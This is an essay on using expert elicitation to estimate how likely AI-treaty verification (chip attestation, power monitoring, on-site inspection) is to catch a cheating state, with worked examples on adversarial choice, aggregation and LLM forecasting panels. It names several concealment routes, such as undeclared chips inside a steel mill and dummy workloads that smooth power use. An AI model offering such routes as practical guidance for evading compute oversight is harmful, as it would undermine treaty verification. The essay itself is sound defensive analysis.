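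Their approach would suit a treaty, because a cheating state also has to get through a series of steps, one for each verification layer. But experts have to answer each question for about five levels of AI ability, and a single model can take up to a month of their part-time work. A treaty panel's questions would multiply in the same way if it varied the size of the violation and the method of concealment.

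One technical choice in the method could make a large difference to a detection probability. When Murray and colleagues combine the steps, they draw all the values in each simulation from the same expert. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a state evades each of three layers, given that it has evaded the ones before. One of them thinks the state is very capable and the other does not:

| | Evades attestation | Evades power monitoring | Evades inspection | Evades all three | Detection probability |
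|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 27% |
| Expert B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3% | 97% |
| Average of the two final results | | | | 38% | 62% |
| Layers averaged first | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% | 78% |

Averaging the experts' estimates layer by layer gives a detection probability of 78%, which is 16 percentage points higher than the average of their overall estimates. Layer-by-layer averaging combines A's view of one layer with B's view of another, which treats a state's skill at evading one layer as unrelated to its skill at evading the next. If the experts disagree about how capable the state is, the average of their overall estimates is safer.

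Murray and colleagues also tested whether one of their reviewers was paying attention. They falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent a cybersecurity expert to check, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. They tested only one person, but organisers could easily repeat the test on a treaty panel, where tired experts might otherwise approve whatever number is in the briefing.

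### Confidence in a long argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of one, in which every part had to hold. They assumed that the parts were independent, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95.

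The case for trusting a verification regime has a similar structure. It might depend on seven conditions, including a complete list of chips, secure keys, working meters and prompt access for inspectors. If experts put each at 90%, the chance that all seven hold is only 48%. Extra layers can raise this figure if the regime still works when one layer fails. Barrett and colleagues likewise expect better results where several separate arguments support the same claim.

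To get probabilities for the parts, Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi panel that used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, instead of people. They assigned the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, though its probabilities were also less extreme. A forecaster can be well calibrated by avoiding extreme probabilities, so this result doesn't show that the panel had more knowledge than the human forecasters.

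The panel was more often wrong when the copies disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Disagreement would therefore be a useful warning, but further rounds tend to reduce it. The final average also gives more weight to copies whose answers vary less from round to round, because Barrett and colleagues regard such answers as more credible. On a human panel, this rule would reward stubbornness. An expert who halved her estimate after reading about a new way to defeat attestation would lose influence to one who ignored it. Cooke's method is better in this respect because it weights experts by their past accuracy.

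### A panel of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is the most thorough test of such panels. It gives five copies of a language model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The copies estimate a quantity and explain their reasoning, another copy summarises the answers anonymously, and the panel revises its estimates. A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months, while one of the language-model runs that reproduced a human study took about eleven minutes and cost 11 dollars.

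Lorenz and Fritz checked the panel's accuracy on three sets of cybersecurity tests for AI agents, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Estimates from the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other results. When the models were asked to recall Cybench scores without this context, their errors were about three or four times as large, so memory alone doesn't explain the accuracy.

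These results are impressive, but the task was much easier than estimating a detection probability because the panel could see how similar agents had done on the same tests. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions, the correlation disappeared on two of the three sets and was weak on the third. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. A treaty panel would have no table of earlier evasion attempts, and even if it had one, the table would not cover a state that used a new method of concealment.

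The accuracy tests also used only one round, so while they are evidence that the models can make good estimates from good data, they don't show whether feedback improves those estimates.

The panel's estimates of its own uncertainty were worse. The copies' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test set, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. Five copies of one model are also not five independent experts, even with different backgrounds, so an analyst who treated their final agreement as certainty would be badly misled. In the first round of a study about ransomware, copies of the same model with different backgrounds differed by 2.4 points on average, while different models with the same background differed by 4.8. After feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points.

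### Whether agreement with experts is evidence of truth

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human experts on questions whose answers nobody can check. In one earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals would be to develop working malware with the help of AI. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points on average. But the two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6. At least one of the human panels must also have been wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more, so GPT-5.1's agreement with the first panel is a success only if that panel was the more accurate one.

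On the ransomware study, the language models came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. For the most capable AI considered, the humans' median estimate was 30 groups of attackers, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. In a reproduction of a human study on melting ice sheets, the models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median. Lorenz and Fritz find that the panels agree less as the questions move further from known baselines.

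How much a language-model panel's agreement with the experts should count depends on how likely the panel would be to agree if the experts were wrong. Suppose the experts have a 50% chance of being roughly right, and the panel would agree with them 90% of the time if they were right. If it would agree only 30% of the time when they were wrong, its agreement raises the probability that they are right to 75%. If the panel and the experts rely on the same published papers, the panel might agree 80% of the time when the experts were wrong, and the probability rises only to 53%. The second case seems closer to the truth for secret concealment methods, because neither the models nor most of the experts will have read about them.

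Lorenz and Fritz accept that agreement is only supporting evidence, not final proof. They require a panel to be accurate on checkable questions and to respond sensibly to new information. Murray and colleagues likewise accept that agreement between independent methods isn't final proof, since both may be wrong. They hope to register predictions before experiments on how much AI helps attackers, then compare the predictions with the results. A verification panel could do the same with a red-team exercise.

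The ransomware study also contains a clear case of conformity, even though the panelists were language models with no careers to protect. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid a ransom and that those who paid gave 550,000 dollars on average. The question was meant to be about the average payment, but its wording was ambiguous, and four of the five copies of Claude Opus 4.1 multiplied the two figures and started from 165,000 dollars. The fifth read the question as intended and answered 575,000. After the summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, that copy called itself an outlier and cut its answer to 275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one copy that had read the question correctly kept its answer and said the others were probably using a different definition.

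After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every copy of the model gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000. They had found the ambiguity in the original wording by reading the reasoning behind the estimates, which a language-model panel can produce in large amounts at little cost. An organiser could use such a panel to look for badly worded questions about inspections or attestation before asking scarce specialists for a month of their time.

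## The case against putting a probability on an adversary's failure

Even a carefully worded question about inspections may not have a stable answer. Unlike an earthquake, a state that means to cheat will study the checks and choose its method accordingly. How often it fails then depends on what it knows and decides, as well as on how good the checks are. Critics of elicitation in security therefore argue that there is no single, fixed probability of failure for experts to estimate.

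### Two routes past one check

Suppose a state can hide a training run either by tampering with declared chips (route A) or by running undeclared chips inside a steel mill (route B). Verification detects route A 90% of the time and route B 20% of the time. The experts know both rates exactly but have no idea which route the state prefers, so they assume an even split and report a detection probability of 55%. But a state that knows the rates would choose route B, where the detection probability is 20%.

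These experts mistakenly treated the state's choice as random, which they could do even with perfect scores on seed questions about the equipment. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the state knew the rates, and that it would otherwise choose at random, they should have said 37.5%.

The average is also a poor guide to spending. Raising the detection rate for route A from 90% to 100% lifts the average to 60%, but the state still takes route B and faces a 20% risk of detection. Raising the rate for route B from 20% to 30% also lifts the average to 60%, and it increases the state's risk by ten points.

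### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a ranking of 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. It relied on probabilities elicited from dozens of specialists in biological weapons for each step of an attack, including which target the terrorists would select, which pathogen they would choose and whether they would manage to acquire it. Analysts multiplied these probabilities along an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences of events, and combined the results with estimates of the harm.

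The Department of Homeland Security asked a committee of scientists to review the work, and the committee published its criticisms in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five of the members, says the experts had judged terrorists' decisions as they would judge the chance of an earthquake or a reactor failure. The committee concluded that the department should not build later assessments on this one. Some of its complaints did not concern adversaries, such as errors in the mathematics and disease models far more detailed than the data could support, so the episode is not a clean test of elicitation.

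Parnell and colleagues illustrate the main objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center being the target and another small probability to aeroplanes being the weapon. Multiplying these two probabilities by each other and by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

This illustration is weaker than it seems. If an attack is certain and experts consider 1,000 plans equally plausible, each plan gets a probability of 0.1%, but the probabilities still add up to one, so the small numbers do no harm as long as the analyst adds them up. A better objection is that terrorists look for a plan that will work instead of spreading their efforts over a thousand, and the experts' probabilities don't account for that search.

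### An adversary that does its own research

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, developed this point with the risk analyst Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In their main example, an attacker can attempt attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the defences, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000.

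An attacker who goes by these odds chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes. If it is no, he switches to A. Concentrating on B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. If the attacker can test both plans, he uses A when it works, uses B when only B works, and otherwise stays at home. The same figures imply these expected deaths:

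| What the attacker can test | Defences concentrated on B | Defences split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The right defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities the attacker might act on and choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In this case, that option is to split the defences.

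Brown and Cox's own figures don't support their further claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans. They reason that only then might he call off the attack. He does call it off 28% of the time, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because he no longer attempts a plan that would fail.

The detection probability also depends on how long a state is willing to wait. If a state's chance of evading the checks was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% on any given day, one that acted as soon as the chance reached 50% would evade them 75% of the time, and one that waited for 90% would evade them 95% of the time. The detection probability would be 25% for the first and 5% for the second, even with the same checks and method of concealment. Brown and Cox conclude that the chance of success "given that it occurs" is ambiguous until the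 analyst knows the attacker's rule for deciding when to act.

Even a long record of past attempts can mislead. In another of their invented examples, the defender has results for about 2,100 attacks but doesn't know which attackers were highly trained:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
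| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A looks easier in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Red-team results on AI verification could mislead in the same way if the organisers sent their best team against chip attestation and a weaker one against power monitoring.

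### Whether ignorance rules out a probability

Brown and Cox were answering Barry Ezell and colleagues, who in 2010 had defended probabilistic analysis of terrorism. Ezell's group argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems. *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (Ezell and von Winterfeldt, 2009) had earlier defended the method by citing more than 30 years of use in fields such as industrial safety and medicine, though hazards in those fields rarely change in response to the analysis.

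Ezell added in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have.

Ezell's side has the stronger argument on the narrow point. An analyst can't know the result of a secret test, but she can average over its possible results. Brown and Cox do this themselves when they give a 60% chance that the attacker's research will favour B, which yields a usable probability of 60% for attack B. The naive analysis goes wrong because it fails to account for the attacker's research.

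If the defender doesn't know what research is possible, experts can put probabilities on that too, but they are then guessing at capabilities that a rival hides. Brown and Cox object to analysts who skip modeling what an attacker may learn, which they say is often possible, and instead ask for a probability of the attacker's choice. They don't object to expert judgment itself.

### Estimating each route and calculating the choice

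A treaty panel can avoid that shortcut by estimating the detection rate for each route and then calculating which route the state would choose. The committee had recommended much the same for bioterrorism. Parnell and colleagues list three kinds of model, all of which calculate the actions that best serve the terrorists' aims, so nobody has to assign probabilities to those actions. In one, the defender invests in full view, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts using what those investments provided. In a treaty version, governments would choose the checks, the cheating state would choose its route, and inspectors would respond to the alarms.

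This division also gives the experts questions they are better able to answer. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, doubts that every field has people who can predict. In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he says this doubt should grow as questions move from natural science and well-tested models towards individual and social behaviour. Experts are therefore better placed to judge whether a meter would detect a given load than which building a foreign ministry would choose.

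The calculation has to include the other losses each route would cause, as well as its detection rate. If getting caught would lose the state twice what it hopes to gain, a 20% risk on route B is an expected loss of 0.4 of the gain, and cheating looks attractive. If working inside a steel mill also slowed the project enough to lose another 0.7 of the gain, the total loss would be 1.1 times the gain, and the state would do better to comply, even though inspectors would probably have missed the project.

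The detection probability can have a fixed value even when the adversary acts strategically. Suppose inspectors can watch only one of two routes closely at a time. When they watch route A, they detect 90% of violations on A and 20% on route B. When they watch B, they detect 30% of violations on A and 80% on B. If they choose at random each time, with a 5 in 12 chance of watching A, the detection probability is 55% on both routes. A state that knows all of these figures still faces a 55% chance of detection, provided it can't find out which route the inspectors are watching.

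Estimates of this kind are also less likely than a forecast of the state's choice to become wrong once published. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's list of five attacks, ranked by likelihood, and picks the middle one, reasoning that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two probably wouldn't work. The ranking is then wrong because he read it. A 20% detection rate for route B doesn't change just because the state learns of it, but the state might learn from the reasoning behind the figure how to lower it to 5%. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) suggests that a cleared or jointly trusted panel could handle the sensitive tests, keep the methods secret and release its conclusions with ranges of uncertainty. It would be safer for such a panel to release the lowest rate without naming the route.

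The calculation becomes harder when the experts are unsure of the rates. Suppose each of two routes has a detection rate of either 20% or 80%, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each route averages 50%, so an analyst who compares averages concludes that the state faces a 50% chance of detection. But a state that has tested the checks knows the true rates and can choose the route with the lower one. There is a 75% chance that at least one rate is 20%, so the state faces only a 35% chance of detection on average. With five such routes, the average falls to about 22%. The analyst has to let the simulated state choose a route after each draw of the rates, and then average the results.

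### Averaging experts who hold different models

The order of these steps matters even more when experts disagree about how the world works. Like O'Hagan, Morgan worries that an average may represent nobody's view, and he generally prefers to show the range of expert judgments without combining them. He thinks analysts should never combine experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model, where the result for an average input can differ from the average of the results.

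A cheating state's choice of the weakest route is non-linear in this sense. Suppose one expert believes that inspectors catch route A 90% of the time and route B 20%, because she trusts chip attestation and thinks electricity records are easy to falsify. Her colleague believes the opposite:

| | Route A | Route B | Rate facing a state that knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 20% | 20% |
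| Second expert | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Rates averaged first | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The experts disagree about the detection rates for both routes but agree that an informed state faces a 20% chance of detection. Averaging their rates for each route before calculating that chance gives 55%, which both experts reject. Running each expert's rates through the whole calculation separately avoids this problem. Murray and colleagues similarly keep each expert's answers together in their simulations of cyberattacks.

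If the final results still differ, Morgan would publish them side by side. Defenders of aggregation can reply that a government has to make one decision and may want to base it on one distribution. They can produce one by averaging at the end of the calculation, where averaging does much less damage, as long as they also publish the separate results.

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, though he accepts that a well-run study can help when a decision must be made before the research is done. For AI verification, some of that research is feasible. A red team could try to hide a computing load from a set of power meters. A ministry that commissioned a panel instead would get only the experts' guesses about how that trial would have gone. The panel would be more useful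 for helping the ministry decide which trials to fund.

### Whether signing a treaty implies a number

Defenders of elicitation can also argue that a government deciding whether to sign a treaty makes an assumption about the detection probability even if it never writes one down. A government that expects its partner to cheat might gain one unit of security if inspectors caught the violation in time and lose three if they didn't. Signing would then make sense only if it thought the detection probability was above 75%. If it signed without asking experts for an estimate, it would still be acting as though the probability were that high, but nobody could have examined the assumption.

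Using words instead of numbers doesn't help much either. When Morgan and colleagues asked senior advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to "likely", the advisers' minimums ranged over four orders of magnitude.

This argument is limited, however, because a decision shows at most which side of a threshold a government is on, and the threshold depends on what the government values. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, both numbers set by political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. Nobody could infer a detection probability from either number, because inspections were also opportunities for espionage.

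Brown and Cox would add that robust optimisation lets a government act without settling on one probability, but someone still has to decide which probabilities to guard against. In the example above, a government signs if it guards against detection probabilities from 80% to 95%, and refuses if it guards against those from 20% to 95%. If the range always includes zero, in case the state can evade detection completely, the government never signs. Choosing the range is itself an expert judgment, which a panel could make by the same fixed rules. The sceptics have a good case against using a single number that hides the state's choice, but a much weaker case against consulting experts.

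### Routes that nobody has listed

All of these replies start from a list of routes, and a state may have one that isn't on it. If $u$ is the probability that the state uses an unlisted route, the overall detection probability is

$$D = (1-u)\,D_{\text{listed}} + u\,D_{\text{unlisted}}.$$

Suppose the panel calculates a 55% chance of detecting a violation that uses one of the listed routes. If there is a 30% chance that the state uses an unlisted route, and the checks would catch that only 5% of the time, the overall chance of detection falls to 40%. Refining the 55% does not improve the 30% or 5% estimates. The panel can be asked for those too, but its members would be estimating how much they have all overlooked, and the state will tend to use an unlisted route when it expects the checks to miss it.

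Comparing lists from separate teams gives a rough estimate of how many routes they have all missed. If one team lists 20 routes and another lists 15, with 12 in common, they have found 23 between them. The capture-recapture formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 20 × 15 / 12, or 25, which leaves two undiscovered. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to think of, and neither is likely. Both teams will tend to find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher. A state needs only one route that the teams missed, and it can employ specialists for years to look for it.

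Nobody can prove that a list of evasion routes is complete, so opponents of a treaty can always appeal to routes that might be missing. Daley describes how critics of a nuclear test ban used cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but critics made the most generous assumptions about how well it would work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Scientists could narrow that disagreement by studying the geology, but they can't test a route that nobody has described yet.

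## Whether scores on known questions carry over to an event nobody has seen

Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions makes sense only if experts who do well on those questions also do well on the target question. For many target questions, someone can eventually check this because the event is noticed when it happens, as when a pipe bursts in a reactor. But when a state hides a training run and inspectors miss it, only the state knows there was anything to find. If inspectors have caught three violations, their detection rate is 100% if there were only three and 10% if there were thirty. The inspectorate doesn't know how many there were, so it can't tell which experts estimated the detection probability correctly.

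Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, accepts that most targets can't be observed in time for the decision. He argues that experts who beat the average on the seed questions are unlikely to be consistently worse than average elsewhere. At worst, their skill won't carry over, and choosing them will be like choosing at random. This seems right for most natural quantities, but it can fail for questions about concealment, because the seed questions an analyst can find may favour experts who misjudge how much stays hidden.

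### How far the skill travels

*Validation and Expert Judgement*, a short note that lists Cooke as its contact, describes two ways to test the weights on fresh questions. An analyst can wait for the answers to the target questions, or split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. According to Cooke, only a few studies have observed the answers to their target questions. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from splitting seeds, where performance weights have usually beaten equal weights. Skill seems to carry over between questions on the same list, but for most panels nobody has checked whether it carries over to the target questions.

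One early result suggests that skill at answering questions on one subject doesn't carry over very far to another. In 1988, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs compared experts' answers to general-knowledge questions with their answers to questions from their own field. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that the experts did no better than non-experts on general knowledge, and that their scores on it didn't predict how they would do in their field. An analyst therefore can't choose chip engineers for a treaty panel by testing their general knowledge.

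Colson and Cooke conclude that seed questions should closely resemble the target questions. The result behind that advice should also make an analyst less confident about unusual targets. How well an expert states uncertainty apparently depends on the subject, so an engineer who did it well for Venice might not do it well for chips. It may also depend on the kind of question within a subject. A laboratory trial with doctored circuit boards and a foreign agency's secret way of defeating attestation both belong to chip security, but an expert could judge her own uncertainty very well for the first and poorly for the second, or the reverse.

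The usual random split of seed questions can't settle this, because it puts the same kinds of question in both halves. A harder test would hold out a whole category. For example, an analyst could set the weights using questions about ordinary equipment faults, then test those weights on questions where somebody was trying to deceive the experts. If performance weights still beat equal weights, that would be much better evidence for using them on a treaty. According to the note, nobody knows the best way to split seeds, and the question deserves high priority. Researchers could begin with panels that have already answered several kinds of question.

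### An answer that no agency will publish

Seed questions that look almost ideal can still differ from the target questions. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the Great Lakes in which nine experts estimated the damage done by species that had arrived in ships since the St Lawrence Seaway opened. The 13 seed questions asked for figures that government agencies had not yet released, such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. The 41 target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for what they would have been in 2006 and 2025 if the species had never arrived.

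The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Two experts received all the weight, and their combined distributions had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.044 for the equally weighted ones. This is a strong case for performance weights on questions about the lakes as they are. However, an expert may know how many fish the boats bring in and still be wrong about lakes without the invaders, and no agency will ever publish a figure for those. (The forecasts of the actual catch in 2025 are a different matter. Someone could compare them with the agencies' figures and see whether the two chosen experts beat the other seven over such a long period.)

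A question about a hundred imaginary violations is more like the question about the lakes without invaders, because even if a treaty is signed, states won't make a hundred independent attempts under the stated conditions and report the results.

In the Great Lakes study, the two sets of weights gave similar medians for the damage, but equal weighting gave ranges that were 34% wider on average. The two experts' narrower ranges are an improvement only if their skill extends to the imaginary lakes. Otherwise the ranges are too narrow, and nobody will find out. A treaty panel would run the same risk and should worry about it more, because a state confident of its partner's compliance may stop looking for other evidence.

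### Pipe breaks that have never happened

Nuclear engineers have faced a similar problem with better data. If a pipe breaks in a reactor's cooling system, coolant escapes and emergency pumps have to replace it. American regulators wanted to know how often to expect breaks of each size, so they could decide how large a break the emergency system must handle. Small breaks have happened occasionally, but larger ones never have.

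The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how a panel of twelve specialists estimated these frequencies. The panel divided the problem by type of pipe, material and how the metal deteriorates. A few members worked out frequencies for well-defined base cases. Each panellist then estimated how much more or less likely other failures were than the base cases, giving a middle value, 5% and 95% bounds, and reasons, and discussed the answers with the organisers in a day-long interview. The organisers combined the results using geometric means, without weighting panellists by performance. Because experts tend to be overconfident, the organisers also widened relatively narrow ranges.

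For small breaks, they could compare the panel's estimates with what had happened in American reactors up to 2006:

| Small breaks per 10,000 reactor-years | Panel's mean | Operating record |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Pressurised-water reactors, steam generator tubes | 37 | 32 |
| Pressurised-water reactors, all other parts | 19 | 4 |

Two of the three estimates are very close to the record. But many panellists started from base cases calculated from that record, so the agreement mainly shows that the procedure didn't distort what they already knew. It is weak evidence that they could predict something new.

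For the estimate in the last row, the panel deliberately departed from the record because the experts expected a form of corrosion cracking to cause more failures in small parts. Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, found that from 2004 to 2007, after the panel had given its answers, pressurised-water reactors ran for 252 reactor-years without a break of this kind. If the frequency that Eide and colleagues derived from the panel's mean was exactly right, there was a 61% chance of seeing no breaks in that time, so four years of operation by a whole national fleet could hardly distinguish a good estimate from one that was five times too high.

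Extending the record back to 1988 gives 1,179 reactor-years. The derived frequency implies about 2.3 breaks over that period. Eide and colleagues count none, which would happen about 10% of the time if the frequency was right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted one, a 1991 leak that lasted about 16 hours. It averaged 80 gallons a minute, below the threshold of 100 for a break, but briefly reached about 130. If this leak counts as a break, the record is unremarkable, because one break or none would occur about 33% of the time. The panel's apparent accuracy depends heavily on how an analyst classifies this one leak. A treaty panel's record would have the same weakness if the parties disagreed about whether an ambiguous alarm counted as a detected violation.

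Eide and colleagues started from the panel's distribution and updated it with four years of the record that the experts hadn't seen, which cut the mean frequency by more than half. They could do this because a run without breaks is some evidence that breaks are rare. A run without detected violations is much harder to use, since it could mean that states are complying or that the checks are failing.

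There is almost no data for updating the estimates for the largest breaks. The panel's middle estimate for pressurised-water reactors was about one break in 800 million reactor-years, with a 5% bound of one in 29 billion and a 95% bound of one in 12 million. The upper bound is about 2,300 times the lower one, compared with 33 times for the smallest breaks. The experts were right to be less certain where they had less data. But showing with 95% confidence, from operating experience alone, that the frequency is below even the upper bound would take about 37 million reactor-years without a break, or more than 600,000 years at the rate American pressurised-water reactors were running.

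The choice of formula for combining estimates also affected the results more than any other choice the organisers tested. Suppose one expert expects a break once in a billion years and another expects one every 100,000 years. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, gives one in 10 million. The ordinary average gives one in 200,000, which is fifty times as high. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended no single set of estimates for every purpose, because the formulas gave such different results. Seed scores would solve this problem only if they reliably showed which expert was right about breaks nobody had seen.

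This was a favourable case for extrapolation because the same specialists judged the same pipes, and physics connects small cracks to large ones. The organisers told them to assume that plants comply with the regulations, and didn't consider how deliberate violations would affect the frequencies. A treaty panel would have to estimate the effect of deliberate violations.

### When the field changes during the forecast

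The pipe panel could also assume that reactors would keep running much as they had before, but AI experts can't assume that kind of continuity in their field. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of specialists, reported in 2026 that its median expert appears to underestimate progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems, the experts forecast 14%, while AI achieved 33%. The institute adds a caveat about the problem sets, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. One miss on one benchmark is also weak evidence of how well calibrated the experts are.

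Underestimating algorithmic progress would matter to a treaty. Suppose experts think that a forbidden model will require 10,000 H100-equivalents, and estimate the chance of finding a building with a row of cooling towers. If better algorithms reduce the requirement to 3,000, the state can use a building that looks like a hospital from above. The experts' estimate for the larger facility may be sound, but it no longer describes the violation a state would commit. Good scores on questions about satellite images wouldn't protect them from this mistake. An analyst would need separate seed questions on AI progress, preferably ones that resolve within a few months, so that the experts can't look up the answers.

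*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Participants thought that some generalist forecasters with good records could compete with specialists on certain questions, but doubted that this would extend to questions that were both highly technical and new, such as how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. They considered specialists the most valid source of estimates, but scarce, because few people know both the field under threat and how AI is developing.

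A generalist's record may cover hundreds of elections, wars and economic statistics, while a panel usually answers only ten or fifteen seed questions. Her calibration is therefore much better established than a chip engineer's, but on questions less similar to detecting a treaty violation. The workshop left open whether the length of the record or its relevance matters more. An analyst could find out by giving generalists and chip engineers the same technical seed questions, including some about attempts at concealment.

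Jackson and colleagues also note that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. They see the growing use of elicitation partly as compensation for tests that don't measure what a risk model needs. They acknowledge that nobody can validate a model without comparing it with real outcomes, and that waiting for those outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. Their partial answer is to check individual components by experiment. The workshop's conclusions are opinions rather than results, and they concern AI risks, not treaties. But checking components would suit verification well, because an analyst can write seed questions about each experiment before anyone sees the results.

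### Seeds for chips, meters and hidden sites

Colson and Cooke advise analysts to look for seeds in forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual subsets of existing data. They warn that reviewers will reject the experts' weights if they don't think the seeds are a fair test for the target. Two rival governments would scrutinize the seeds closely, so they should probably agree on them before the experts answer. Each verification layer has an obvious source of seeds, but each source has a different fault.

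For chip attestation, an analyst could base a known question on how long researchers took to break chips that had passed a security evaluation. It would be better to ask, "Of 20 chips that passed this evaluation in the same year, how many had a published attack within five years?" than to ask for the average time, which would be misleading because it leaves out chips that nobody has broken yet. The first question has a definite answer and makes experts think about how long protection lasts once people start attacking it.

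Published attacks make chips look harder to break than they are, because an intelligence service that breaks a chip has strong reasons to keep it secret. Academic teams also choose targets that will interest other academics, and they usually have less money than a state. An expert could therefore know this literature thoroughly and answer the seed questions very well without knowing much about what a well-funded agency can do. The people who do know may be unable to take part, or may have to answer without using what they know.

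For power monitoring, researchers can measure how often a classifier correctly identifies a workload from its electricity use. They can turn as many of these measurements as they like into seed questions, and keep the results secret until the experts have answered. But if the operators in the trial aren't trying to hide anything, the seed questions test only how well experts understand ordinary computing. A specialist may correctly predict that a classifier will recognise 95% of training runs, but have no idea how far that rate will fall when the operator runs dummy work to smooth out the load.

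The remedy is to ask the questions in pairs. The analyst first asks for the classifier's success rate on ordinary workloads at a fixed false alarm rate, then describes a method of disguise and asks for the success rate on the same workloads after a red team has used it. Experts' scores on the disguised workloads are the ones that bear on a treaty. If experts who predict well on ordinary workloads also predict well on disguised ones, that would be direct evidence that their skill carries over to cases of hiding. If they don't, the analyst knows not to weight experts by their scores on the easier questions. Either way, the trial covers only methods of disguise that the red team thought of.

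For on-site inspection and the search for hidden facilities, an analyst might ask experts how many years known covert weapons sites stayed secret. These seed questions most resemble the target question, because they involve governments hiding real projects from adversaries. They also have the worst bias, because they can't include sites that were never found.

Suppose that governments built 100 covert sites twenty years ago. Half of them are poorly hidden, and each of these has a 25% chance of discovery in every year that it remains secret. The other half are well hidden, and their chance is 3% a year. The expected results are:

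| | Poorly hidden | Well hidden | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found within 5 years | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Found within 20 years | 50 | 23 | 73 |

The true chance of finding a site within five years is 45%. But a historian today knows of only 73 sites, 45 of which were found within five years, and so would estimate 62%. For the well-hidden sites, which are the best guide to a careful state's sites, the true chance is 14% and the historian would estimate about 30%. A longer record helps only if searchers eventually find almost every site.

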